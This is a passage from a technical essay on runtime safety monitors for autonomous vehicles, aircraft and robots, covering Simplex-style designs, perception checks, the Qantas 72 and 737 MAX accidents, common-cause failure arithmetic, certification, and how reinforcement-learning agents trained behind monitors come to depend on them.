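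NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), designed mainly for uncrewed aircraft, ranks tasks by how serious the consequences of failure would be. Separate monitors detect terrain, other aircraft, airspace boundaries and other hazards. A central function called the Moral Compass gives control to the task with the most serious consequence. NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* lists the priorities as people, then property, then the mission, so EVAA may sacrifice a drone to avoid a piloted aircraft.

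In *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, Skoog classes a mid-air collision as loss of life and a collision with the ground as loss of property. For an F-16 with a pilot on board, both would be loss of life. The right order of priority therefore depends on who is in the aircraft, and engineers cannot just copy it from one aircraft type to another.

In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog prefer several simple monitors to one large one because they consider them more robust and easier to verify. This design requires a switch with many positions and a set of rules to operate it. In flight tests that began in May 2017, the first version of NASA's EVAA resolved conflicts between following a route, avoiding a 600-foot obstacle and staying out of a no-fly zone.

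Ranking the monitors can still lead to a bad choice if the winning monitor doesn't take the others into account. For example, an aircraft in a valley may have another aircraft approaching. Turning left would avoid the other aircraft by the widest margin but lead into a hillside, while climbing would avoid both. A system that gives control to the air-collision monitor may turn left, whereas an integrated monitor would climb because it checks every escape manoeuvre against both hazards.

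The F-16's integrated system, Auto ICAS, was a step in this direction. NASA's plan for EVAA combines improved versions of the F-16's ground- and air-collision systems in one program. In a simulated flight over the Sierra Nevada, the ground-collision monitor indicated that a left turn would clear the terrain but a right turn or straight flight would not. In Skoog's diagram of EVAA's second version, the monitors also report which manoeuvres would fail, sorted by consequence. The central function can then look for a manoeuvre that no monitor rules out.

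An integrated monitor sometimes has to act earlier than either separate monitor would. If another aircraft blocks Auto GCAS's last-moment pull-up, the integrated monitor has to act while some other escape is still open. It then enforces a joint envelope, which corresponds to K(C₁ ∩ C₂) in the car example, and interrupts the pilot more often.

Joint envelopes are an active research topic. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) constructs sets of limits that are compatible from the start. *From Vertices to Convex Hulls* (Mousavi, Tan and Ames, 2026) checks compatibility at the corner points of a region of states and, for equations of a suitable form, extends the result to every state in between. A calculation of this kind would show the car's designers, before anyone drove it, that it cannot meet both limits when it encounters a stopped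 car.

The third premise therefore holds for limits that share a joint envelope, but not in general. If the limits are ranked by priority, the argument's conclusion applies to the top-ranked limit, and each lower limit holds only while it does not conflict with a higher one.

### Where a limit should sit

Limits close to the motors are the simplest. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) puts thrust limits and an emergency override next to the actuators, in circuits that work independently of the software above them. The paper presents a concept, without a prototype or measurements. A thrust limit needs almost no model of the world, but the same limit applies whether a drone is heading for a landing pad or into a no-fly zone.

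A limit at mission level can take the goal into account. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tests one in a driving simulator. Each simulated car had to visit certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted zones and finish before its fuel ran out. The researchers inserted faults into the high-level commands, so that a car might drive normally but miss a checkpoint. Their monitor predicts the car's motion and mission progress several steps ahead. It rejects a command if the car would get into danger or could no longer complete the mission, and a fallback controller then keeps the car in lane and slows it down. The table gives averages over 108 runs for each method.

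| Method | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Restricted-zone violations | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex, checking driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Mission monitor without prediction | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Mission monitor with prediction | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

The Simplex monitor detected no mission faults because everything it measured was normal. The monitor without prediction detected many of them, but often too late to save the mission. Predicting one step ahead raised mission completion only to 52 per cent. Predicting four steps ahead raised it to 72 per cent, and further steps added almost nothing.

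In runs without faults, a look-ahead of four steps also rejected 8 per cent of acceptable commands, compared with 11 per cent for six steps and 2 per cent for eight. This erratic pattern is probably due to a small sample, since the completion rates in that test are all multiples of one sixth.

The mission monitor also helped when commands came from a neural network instead of a hand-written planner. In Tsai and Hariri's pilot test of 36 runs per method, a network that had learned motorway driving completed 28 per cent of missions by itself, 25 per cent with a Simplex monitor and 75 per cent with the mission monitor.

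None of this guarantees a safe system. The mission monitor missed about two faults in five. In all 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback had started but did not prevent the failure, and in 24 the car also broke a driving-safety limit. They mainly blame the weak fallback controller. The monitor also depends on predictions of traffic, progress and fuel use, and engineers would have to verify all these predictions before they could call the monitor a small, trusted component.

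*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* proposes checking each limit at the stage where the necessary information becomes available. A system can check the meaning of an instruction before it observes the world, the suitability of an action once it has estimated the state of the world, and the physical motion while the control loop runs. The paper argues that a design with fewer than three stages either leaves one kind of harm unchecked or rebuilds the three stages inside one component. This assumes that the three kinds of information are strictly separate, but they may not be. For example, a robot can't determine what "put the box down over there" means until it has observed its surroundings.

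In 4D/RCS, too, a rule about a distant village and a rule about a ditch belong at different levels. Most machines will therefore need limits at several levels, and somebody has to show that these work together. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) shows how much is missing even with a single limit. Its wheeled robot uses unverified navigation software to inspect nuclear sites, and a separate program must stop the robot when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres.

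The researchers proved that whenever this program registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. They also proved that a small intermediary program replaces every speed command with zero once it receives a stop request. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into the robot's path, and it stopped every time.

The two proofs do not add up to a proof that the robot never hits anything. "Eventually" sets no deadline, and neither proof mentions the robot's speed. Suppose the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then slows by 2 metres per second each second. To stop within 5 centimetres, its speed v must satisfy

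0.1v + v²/4 ≤ 0.05, and therefore v ≤ 0.29 metres per second

The stop rule thus relies on the navigation software never approaching an obstacle faster than that, which no contract or monitor enforces. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that Safe-ROS lacks "global or compositional guarantees", which limits what they can claim about the safety of the whole robot. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues still listed moving from evidence about components to a claim about the whole system as an open problem. They want contracts that allow for uncertain perception and that engineers can recheck piece by piece when they update a learned component.

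## Whether the monitor sees the true state and fails independently

The program that enforces the stop rule in Safe-ROS has only sensor data to work from, and every other limit discussed so far also depends on measurements. The fourth premise of the argument for runtime limits is that these measurements match the real state closely enough. SOTER states this assumption explicitly for its drone.

### Errors that a margin can cover and errors that it cannot

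Small measurement errors do little harm if engineers know how large they can be. Take the car approaching a wall, which is inside its envelope while h = −2x₁ − x₂² is zero or positive. Suppose its sensors may overstate the distance to the wall by up to δ metres and understate the speed by up to η metres per second. At a measured speed v, the true value of h can then be lower than the measured one by at most

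2δ + 2vη + η²

With δ = 0.1, η = 0.05 and v = 1.8, this comes to about 0.38. The engineers add that to the margin for the monitor's reaction time, so the car brakes about 19 centimetres earlier.

No margin helps if the perception software fails to detect the wall. The monitor then calculates h from the distance to whatever is behind the wall, or has no obstacle to calculate it from. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, point out that earlier Simplex designs for cars allowed for uncertain positions and speeds but not for undetected obstacles. They examined four fatal collisions involving automated driving for which investigators had published reports. In three of them, the system did not detect the obstacle in the car's path, which was a truck in one case, a white semi-trailer in another and a crash barrier in the third. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification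 of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her. All four crashes therefore involved a perception failure, though four cases are too few to give a rate, and a missed detection need not be the only cause of a crash.

The F-16's collision avoidance system had an easier task because it compared the aircraft's measured motion with a stored map of the ground. A road vehicle or a robot that works among people has to work out what is in front of it from camera images and laser reflections. Jackson and colleagues consider this interpretation more complicated and error-prone than the control that follows it. A standard Simplex design replaces only the controller, and both controllers rely on the same perception software. That software therefore has to be correct, although nobody has verified it. Verifying it is hard even in principle. Engineers train a network to find pedestrians because they cannot write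 down exactly what a pedestrian looks like, so they have no specification to check the network against.

### Adding a simple detector

Perception Simplex runs a second obstacle detector alongside the learned one. The learned driving software keeps control as long as it has detected every obstacle that matters.

Bansal and colleagues first reduced what the second detector has to determine. To avoid a collision, a car needs only the distance to the obstacle's nearest point and a line on the road that it must not cross, whether the obstacle is a lorry or a wall. Underestimating the distance slows the car down but cannot cause a crash, so only overestimates need a strict bound.

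The second detector, an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering, uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. A rotating LiDAR has a vertical stack of lasers, each at a different angle. On a flat road, neighbouring beams land at different distances but at the same height, so a line joining the two points is level. When a beam hits an obstacle, the line tilts upwards. If the tilt changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair of points to the next, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

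Suppose the LiDAR is 2 metres above the road, with beams pointing 5, 4.5 and 4 degrees below the horizontal, and there is a box 24 metres away. The first beam hits the road at 22.9 metres. The second hits the box 11 centimetres above the ground, and the line between these two points tilts by only 5.6 degrees, which is too little for the algorithm to mark the box. The third beam reaches the box's position at a height of 32 centimetres. If the box is taller than that, the third beam hits it directly above the second, the line between those two points tilts by 90 degrees, and the algorithm is certain to mark the box. The algorithm can miss a box 20 centimetres tall, because the third beam passes over it.

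This reasoning gives a minimum height at each distance above which the algorithm always detects an obstacle. Nobody has managed a comparable analysis for a large neural network. During operation, the system then goes through these steps:

1. The simple detector lists the obstacles it has found.
2. A program checks whether the learned detector's list covers each of them.
3. For any that it does not cover, the program works out whether the obstacle and the car could be in the same place before the car can stop.
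4. If they could, the car brakes. Otherwise the learned software keeps control.

Braking must begin early enough, so the car also needs a speed limit. If a is its braking strength, L the longest computing delay and D the distance at which detection is certain, less a small safety margin, the highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

In the simulations of Bansal and colleagues, a was 7.5 metres per second squared, L was 0.01 seconds, and the obstacle was the back of a car, 0.75 metres high. The resulting speed limit was 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 kilometres per hour. At that speed, the formula gives a D of about 21 metres, although the LiDAR had a range of 100 metres in clear air. The wide spacing of its beams at long range set the speed limit, so a sensor with more closely spaced beams would allow a higher one.

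The researchers tested the detector on recordings from Waymo's vehicles of 16 scenes in clear weather, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison found that the detector had correctly detected 7,402 of them. The researchers examined the other 163 by eye and concluded that the detector had missed none. In 153 cases the label was larger than the real object or out of place, and in 10 the detector had split one vehicle into two. This is encouraging, but the researchers were judging the doubtful cases for a method they had proposed themselves. The 7,565 labels also include the same vehicle in successive frames, so there were far fewer separate tests.

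In 2,400 simulated runs, a car approached a stationary vehicle at various speeds and from various distances. In one set of runs, the researchers hid the stationary vehicle from the learned software. Below the speed limit, the results were identical to those of a car that braked from the first moment, which is the best any safety system could do. Above the limit, the car collided more often than one that braked from the first moment.

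The guarantee covers only obstacles that are standing still or moving away, so it excludes a pedestrian stepping into the road. The detector can miss objects that are too low, too narrow, or sloping at less than 10 degrees, as well as surfaces that absorb laser light or let it through. Haze typically cuts a LiDAR's range tenfold and dense fog a hundredfold, according to values cited by Bansal and colleagues. For the simulated car, haze would leave 10 metres of range and lower the speed limit to about 12 metres per second. Dense fog would leave 1 metre of range and no guarantee at any speed, because the algorithm needs at least one reflection from the road in front of the obstacle and this LiDAR's nearest one is 3.9 metres away.

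### Letting the learned and simple detectors cooperate

The simple detector does not know where the lanes are, so it can stop a car for an obstacle the car would have passed safely. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, try to reduce these stops by letting the learned software and the safety layer exchange information.

In one approach, if the learned planner proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends it the limit that the action would break, such as the position of an overlooked obstacle, and triggers replanning. The car follows the new plan only if the safety layer can verify it, and otherwise brakes. This does not weaken the guarantee, because every action still has to pass the same check.

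The safety layer uses the learned software's estimate of the lane boundaries to decide how to respond to an obstacle the software has overlooked. It brakes if the obstacle is in the car's own lane, releases the throttle if it is in a neighbouring lane, and ignores it if it is further away. Designers normally keep learned outputs out of the safety layer, so Bansal and colleagues explain when an exception is acceptable. They draw the software as a graph in which an arrow from one function to another means that a fault in the first can spread to the second. The safety layer may not use anything upstream of the learned obstacle detector, because a single upstream fault could then mislead both that detector and the safety layer's own. It may use a function that has no chain of arrows to or from the learned obstacle detector, and they count lane detection as one.

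If only the obstacle detector fails, the car is as safe as before. If lane detection fails as well, it is less safe. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane fault leads to harm directly, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. When both functions are faulty, the chance of harm is

Perception Simplex: f₁

Synergistic Simplex: f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

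No safety layer: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂

If all three chances are one half, the results are 50, 62.5 and 75 per cent. Bansal and colleagues accept the increase because a car that misjudges its lane is already in danger. Similarly, every Simplex design for cars assumes that the brakes work.

Their test of independence has a gap, however, because two functions with no arrows between them can still share a source further up. In the experiments, one neural network produced both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections from the same cameras and LiDAR. A dirty lens or an unfamiliar scene could spoil both at once, and the new design is weaker when that happens.

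Bansal and colleagues tested the lane link in a driving simulator, in daylight with no other traffic. The learned driver overlooked a stationary obstacle in or close beside the car's lane. Each result below comes from ten runs.

| System | Obstacle in lane: collisions per run | Obstacle beside lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 1 | 100% |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 10% |
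| Synergistic Simplex (lane link only) | 0 | 70% |

No system collided with the obstacle beside the lane. When the obstacle was in the lane, the car never finished its route with either safety layer, because each run ended once the car stopped. The request for a new plan was tested in a different simulator, because the learned driver in the first could not accept added limits. In the second simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 routes. Ten runs without a collision would by themselves support only a collision rate below about 26 per cent, so the safety claim depends on the proof and its assumptions, which include stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection.

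### Checking evidence instead of looking again

Jackson and colleagues considered giving the monitor its own simplified perception but decided against it. A monitor should be verifiable, as well as tolerant and sensitive in the senses described earlier, and they argue that a monitor with its own perception cannot be all three. In snow, for example, many laser beams bounce off snowflakes close to the car. A simple monitor that braked when a tenth of the beams hit something nearby would stop for snow, and could still miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer beams. Software that can tell snow from motorcycles might do better, but it would be too complex to verify.

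The later simulations support this point. Perception Simplex was verifiable and prevented the collisions, but it completed only one in ten routes past a harmless obstacle. Synergistic Simplex recovered most of the ability to get past harmless obstacles by relying on a component that nobody can verify.

Certified Control, the alternative from Jackson and colleagues, relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The main controller has to convince the monitor that its next action is safe, and it does this with a certificate. For driving straight ahead, the process is as follows:

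1. The LiDAR signs each measurement with a cryptographic code, so that the controller cannot invent or alter one.
2. The controller uses whatever software it likes to remove the reflections from snowflakes.
3. It sends the monitor the remaining points, together with the action it proposes.
4. The monitor checks that every point is beyond the car's stopping distance, that the points reach both edges of the lane and its full height, and that no gap between neighbouring points is too wide.
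5. If a check fails, the monitor blocks the action and the car stops.

The check works because a laser beam travels in a straight line, so a reflection from 30 metres away shows that nothing solid was in the beam's path up to that point. If the points are at most 10 centimetres apart in both directions, anything taller and wider than that must block at least one beam. If the controller misclassifies a fallen branch as snow and deletes the points on it, this leaves a gap where the branch is, and the monitor rejects the certificate. Snowflakes are small and scattered, so deleting their points leaves no large gap unless the snow is very heavy.

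The monitor for this check had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller, and Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code met its specification. They tested it on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor accepted certificates when the way was clear and rejected them when the controller had filtered out a cable. The researchers report no collision rates. The LiDAR in these tests did not sign its measurements, although separate timing trials suggested that signing would be fast enough.

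A certificate based on shape cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. It also does not rule out a tall, very thin object standing between two columns of points. The monitor still depends on the sensors being right, because a signature proves only where a measurement came from. If a fault in the controller produces a bad certificate on an empty road, the car stops unnecessarily.

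Lane markings were harder to certify because they are a social convention, not a physical obstacle. The monitor checked that the proposed lines were parallel, the right distance apart and visible in a signed camera image. In recordings of real driving, it caught several errors by openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, but it also rejected correct lines where the paint had faded or other cars hid it. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which is too slow for use on the road.

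Bright reflections can also look like lane markings. Jackson and colleagues tested their geometric check on one image from a car that had nearly driven into a concrete barrier after such an error, and the check rejected the false line. Because other false lines might pass, they added LiDAR points to show that the line lies on the ground. The monitor then relies on the controller's estimate of where the ground is, which brings back part of the original problem.

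### Qantas Flight 72

A protective function can do harm when an aircraft instrument gives it false readings, even though such instruments measure simple physical quantities. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way to Perth with 315 people on board when its flight computers suddenly pushed the nose down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the dive to false readings from one of three sensor units.

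The readings were of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Each of the three units supplied a value, and the computers normally used the average of the values from units 1 and 2. If either of those values differed greatly from the other two, the computers ignored both and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next readings as valid.

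Unit 1 was sending brief false values, or spikes. A single spike did no harm, because it ended before the 1.2 seconds had passed. On this flight, a second spike was present when the computers started using the readings again. In the simulations that ATSB describes, unit 1 gave 50.6 degrees and unit 2 gave 2.3, so the computers used an average of about 26 degrees. Stall protection responded by moving the elevators on the tail by 4 degrees, and at the same time a function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed added 6. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

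The dive threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling and injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously. Unit 3 was working normally throughout, so the median of the three values would have been close to 2.3 degrees. The aircraft had enough sensors to determine the correct value, but its software combined their readings badly.

Each flight computer on the aircraft also had a monitoring channel, which calculated the elevator position separately from the command channel so that the two results could be compared. Both channels used the same method on the same readings. They disagreed only because they had sampled the spike at slightly different moments, and by then the nose was already going down. Control passed to another computer that used the same method, and it commanded a second, milder dive less than three minutes after the first.

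Airbus had written the flight control software to the most demanding level of the standard then in force, and none of its reviews, safety analyses or simulations had revealed the flaw. This was the only such event in over 28 million flight hours, a rate the certification rules allow for an effect this severe. Airbus has since redesigned the calculation so that no single unit can affect it.

Limits on the two protective functions kept the accident from being worse. Below 500 feet, stall protection acted only if a high reading lasted 2 seconds, but the computers rejected any unit whose reading spiked for more than 1 second. The other function was inactive at the low speeds of a landing approach. So a series of spikes near the ground could not have triggered either function.

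### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a weaker defence against false readings. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) lowered the nose at high angles of attack so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report that the left sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high because a repair workshop had miscalibrated it. MCAS responded by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail, which changes pitch more powerfully than the elevators do. Each time the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS could start again five seconds later, and it did so more than twenty times. The investigators listed reliance on a single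 sensor among the contributing factors.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its left angle-of-attack sensor showed 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. In 2022, Ethiopia's investigators attributed the crash to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS. They blamed an electrical fault for the false reading, whereas the US National Transportation Safety Board thought a bird had probably struck the sensor. In either case, the design flaw was that one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS.

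Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. The Indonesian investigators found that assumption wrong. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, it required MCAS to compare both sensors and switch itself off if they differed by more than 5.5 degrees. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one, so switching off is the only safe response. With three sensors, a computer can reject the reading that disagrees and continue, provided the other two are right.

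### The arithmetic of shared faults

Comparing two sensors, or adding a monitor to a controller, works only if the two units seldom fail together. Suppose each unit fails with a probability of 0.001 in any given hour. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with a probability of 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables both. If p is the probability that one unit fails and β is the share of its failures that also disable the other, the probability that both fail is

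βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β at 1 per cent, the first term is 10 in a million and the second is about 1 in a million. The total, 11 in a million, is about ten times the figure for independent units, even though 99 per cent of the failures are independent. The table also gives the result for three units, assuming shared faults disable all of them.

| Share of failures in common | Two units: joint failures per million hours | Three units: joint failures per million hours |
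|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 10% | 101 | 100 |

The third unit makes the system a thousand times safer if the units share no faults, but it makes almost no difference if 1 per cent of failures are in common. Shared failures also reduce the benefit of better units. If each unit failed ten times less often, an independent pair would fail a hundred times less often, but a pair with 1 per cent of failures in common would fail only about eleven times less often.

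Two detectors can fail together even if they share no parts. Suppose it snows heavily in 1 per cent of hours, and each detector fails only then, with a probability of 0.1 per hour. Each detector's average probability of failure is then 0.001 per hour, and multiplying the two averages gives a joint probability of one in a million. But even if their failures during snow are independent, the actual probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 100 in a million, which is a hundred times higher. All three remedies for perception could fail this way, because the learned software and the monitor depend on LiDAR and operate in the same weather. The flight computers on the Qantas aircraft had a similar weakness because they all used the same flawed method.

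Testing cannot establish independence for the most dangerous failures. Two units that each fail once in 100,000 hours can meet aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours only if at most about one failure in 11,000 is shared. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would require about 33,000 failures, none of them shared. Observing that many would take 3.3 billion hours, about as long as testing the whole system directly. Engineers therefore have to use the design to argue for independence, by giving the monitor its own sensors, power supply and computer, and preferably a sensor that works on a different physical principle.

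### What certification asks of the limit

Regulators certified the A330 under rules that require more harmful failures to be rarer. According to the ATSB, a failure that could seriously injure a few people may happen at most about once in 10 million flight hours, compared with once in a billion for one that could destroy the aircraft. Software does not fit this scheme well because, according to FAA guidance from 1988, nobody can feasibly assess how many errors remain in a finished program. Regulators therefore ask for more rigorous development of software whose failure would do more harm. DO-178A, the software standard of the time, states that even this may not be enough for some critical functions and mentions monitoring and redundancy as further measures.

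Such a process starts from written requirements and shows that the program meets them, which is what a learned component lacks. ASTM F3269, a standard for runtime assurance in aircraft, offers a way around the difficulty. ASTM International published it in 2017 for uncrewed aircraft and extended it to aircraft in general in 2021. It allows a "complex function" that nobody has assured to the usual level, provided that the parts around it are assured to the level that the hazard calls for:

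- The monitor must detect that the aircraft is approaching a limit while there is still time to recover, and it needs input data that designers have shown to be trustworthy.
- The backup, which the standard calls a recovery function, must be able to keep the aircraft safe from any state in which it may have to take over.
- The switch must hand control to the backup when the monitor calls for it, and the complex function must not be able to prevent this.

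The certification argument is that the monitor and the backup prevent a failure of the learned component from becoming catastrophic, so the strict requirements apply only to these two smaller parts.

The main objection is that this approach works only if the smaller parts are small and independent. A monitor for altitude or airspeed can meet that condition, but one that has to recognise a pedestrian needs its own perception, which makes it either too crude to be useful or as hard to certify as the component it checks. Certified Control partly answers this objection for obstacles that can be described by their size and position. The Qantas flight illustrates a second difficulty. Verification can miss a mistake in the requirements, so a monitor could be certified with a flawed rule for combining its sensors and repeat that accident.

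Regulators have also begun to write guidance for certifying learned components directly. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates components that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue, and proposes starting with the first kind. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which cover machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them and leave more autonomous systems for later. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have spent several years working on ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard for developing learned components. Bansal and colleagues (2026) still interpret the established software standards for road vehicles and aircraft, ISO 26262 and DO-178C, as excluding unverified learned outputs from a safety layer.

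## How learned controllers behave behind a limit

The fifth premise of the argument for runtime limits is that the guarantee holds whatever the learned component outputs. Several designs described so far satisfy this premise, as long as the machine behaves as the engineers modelled it. For example, the switching margin for the car approaching a wall and SOTER's proof account for the worst command the primary controller can issue.

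### Why the learned component still matters

The primary controller's commands determine which states the machine visits, and therefore how often and under what conditions the monitor has to act.

A car's engineers calculated its envelope for a dry road, so on a wet road its monitor brakes too late to prevent a crash. A cautious controller that always brakes early stops in time anyway, and nobody discovers the error. A controller that keeps its speed until the monitor acts crashes, even though the monitor and the proof are the same in both cases.

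In general,

violations per hour = interventions per hour × probability that an intervention fails

The test flights of Auto GCAS support a failure rate below about one in 560 recoveries. For a pilot who needs a recovery once in 2,000 hours, that means at most one failure in about 1.1 million hours. For a learned controller that needed a recovery every hour, it would mean as many as one failure every 560 hours.

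Training can produce a controller of the second kind. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its network to increase that reward. The most rewarding behaviour is often at the limit. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to move a simulated object that had to stay within 1 unit of the centre, although the reward was highest 2 units from it. The agent learned to approach the edge and brake close to the last safe moment. It never broke the limit, but it left little margin for error in the calculated boundary.

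For the same reason, test results for a monitor may not carry over to a new network, even though the proof does. The 70 successful interventions on the parcel-delivery robot began in states that one faulty controller reached on circular tracks. A different controller might reach the limit on a slope, where nobody has tried the backup.

### Whether agents come to depend on the monitor

An agent that trains behind a monitor may never learn to respect the limit by itself. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect in 880 simulated agents in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They had tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning and found that some of these had given the safer method easier starting positions or better-tuned settings. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared in a fair comparison. They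 therefore trained ten agents, each with a different random seed, in each of 88 set-ups, and tested every trained agent with and without the monitor.

The agents had to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 metres per second. Its main limit was a maximum speed, which fell as it approached and was about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres.

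The four monitors were a switch and a filter, each with an explicit envelope (computed in advance) or an implicit one (simulated during operation). There were five ways of training:

1. without a monitor
2. without a monitor, but with a penalty for breaking the limit
3. with a monitor
4. with a monitor and a penalty for each intervention
5. with a monitor, and with its corrected commands recorded in the training data as if the agent had chosen them

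The table gives the results for two-dimensional docking with the explicit switch and PPO, one of the study's two learning algorithms. The shares of steps are ratios of the published averages.

| Training | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off | Steps with an intervention, monitor on | Steps beyond the limit, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 60% | 47% | 60% | 51% |
| No monitor, penalty | 67% | 68% | 0.14% | 0.15% |
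| Monitor | 85% | 83% | 69% | 67% |
| Monitor, penalty | 88% | 89% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| Monitor, corrected commands | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Agents that trained behind the monitor without a penalty had no reason to slow down, because the monitor slowed them down. Without the monitor, they docked almost as often, so their success rate depended little on it, but they broke the speed limit in two thirds of all steps. Adding a small penalty during training reduced the monitor's interventions more than 400-fold and did not make docking less frequent.

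With the implicit switch, some agents also relied on the monitor to dock. Agents trained without a penalty docked in 92 per cent of runs with the monitor and 34 per cent without it. In two dimensions, training with a penalty narrowed the gap to 73 per cent with the monitor and 46 per cent without it. In three dimensions, agents trained with a penalty docked about equally often either way, in 89 per cent of runs with the monitor and 92 per cent without it.

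The clearest case of dependence on the monitor came from the pendulum. Agents trained with PPO on corrected commands kept the pendulum upright for all 200 steps with the monitor, but for only 65 on average without it. Most other pendulum agents did not need the monitor. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training behind a monitor always carries a risk of dependence, and that chance plays a part, since the outcome differed between random seeds.

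The explicit switch disrupted learning least. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to the switch intervening late, which let the agent gather more varied experience. Agents trained with filters first succeeded sooner but then needed more training to perform well. With the implicit filter, agents in three-dimensional docking did not improve at all.

The study took place entirely in simulation, and the agents received their exact state. Its comparison of PPO and SAC is weak for docking, because the task's designers had chosen the rewards with PPO in mind and agents trained with SAC struggled to dock.

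Agents that depend on the monitor stay within the limit while it works, but they break the limit more often if it misses interventions. Suppose that a monitor misses one necessary intervention in a thousand. The agents in the third row of the table needed 242 interventions per run, so a missed intervention would let them break the limit about once in four runs. The agents in the fourth row needed about one per run, so this would happen about once in 920 runs.

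### When training behind the monitor helps

Hamilton and colleagues ranked training methods by how well the agents performed without a monitor. If the monitor will always be present, performance with it matters more, and an agent benefits from having trained with it.

FAITH, an October 2026 method from Zhang and colleagues, relies on this. One network estimates the greatest harm that would follow an action if the robot then did its best to avoid harm. A second network, the filter, learns to change each requested action as little as possible while keeping that estimate within the limit. The task controller trains behind the filter and receives rewards only for the task.

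On Car-Circle, a standard simulated driving task, controllers trained with the filter averaged a score of 19.2 and never broke the limit. Controllers trained without it, with the filter added only afterwards, averaged 9.0 and broke the limit in 1.6 per cent of runs. The filter corrects one action at a time without regard to the task, so a controller that has not trained with it cannot plan around the corrections.

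Zhang and colleagues also simulated a humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to keep out of protected areas, such as the space around a person. With a filter, the walking robot stayed out in 99.95 per cent of 4,096 runs, compared with 80 per cent without one, and kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered score. When the researchers pushed the robot at the start of each run, it stayed out in 85 per cent of runs with the filter and 22 per cent without. The filtered robot lost about a third of the score in these runs because it often fell away from the protected area instead of keeping its balance.

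These are good results for a learned safety system, but they do not support the fifth premise, because the filter is itself an unverified network. Zhang and colleagues state that it has no formal guarantee. It is also sensitive to its training. In the task with the moving object, when they cut the weight given to safety in training to a quarter, almost every run broke the limit. They also demonstrated the controller on a real humanoid but did not measure how often it succeeded.

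Training does not penalise the controller in FAITH for interventions, and the same setup left many of the 2022 agents dependent on them. Zhang and colleagues compared the FAITH controller with a separately trained controller that had no filter, so their results do not show how the FAITH controller would behave if its own filter failed.

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, combined a monitor with a penalty. Their simulated agents chose a command and how long to hold it before measuring again, since fewer updates save computing and communication. The monitor predicted how far the machine would tilt by the end of that interval. If the predicted tilt was too large, the monitor substituted a backup command and the shortest interval. The table gives the average interval in seconds over three random seeds.

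| Task | With monitor and penalty | Without either |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 | 0.266 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 | 0.167 |
| Two-dimensional quadrotor | 0.281 | 0.222 |

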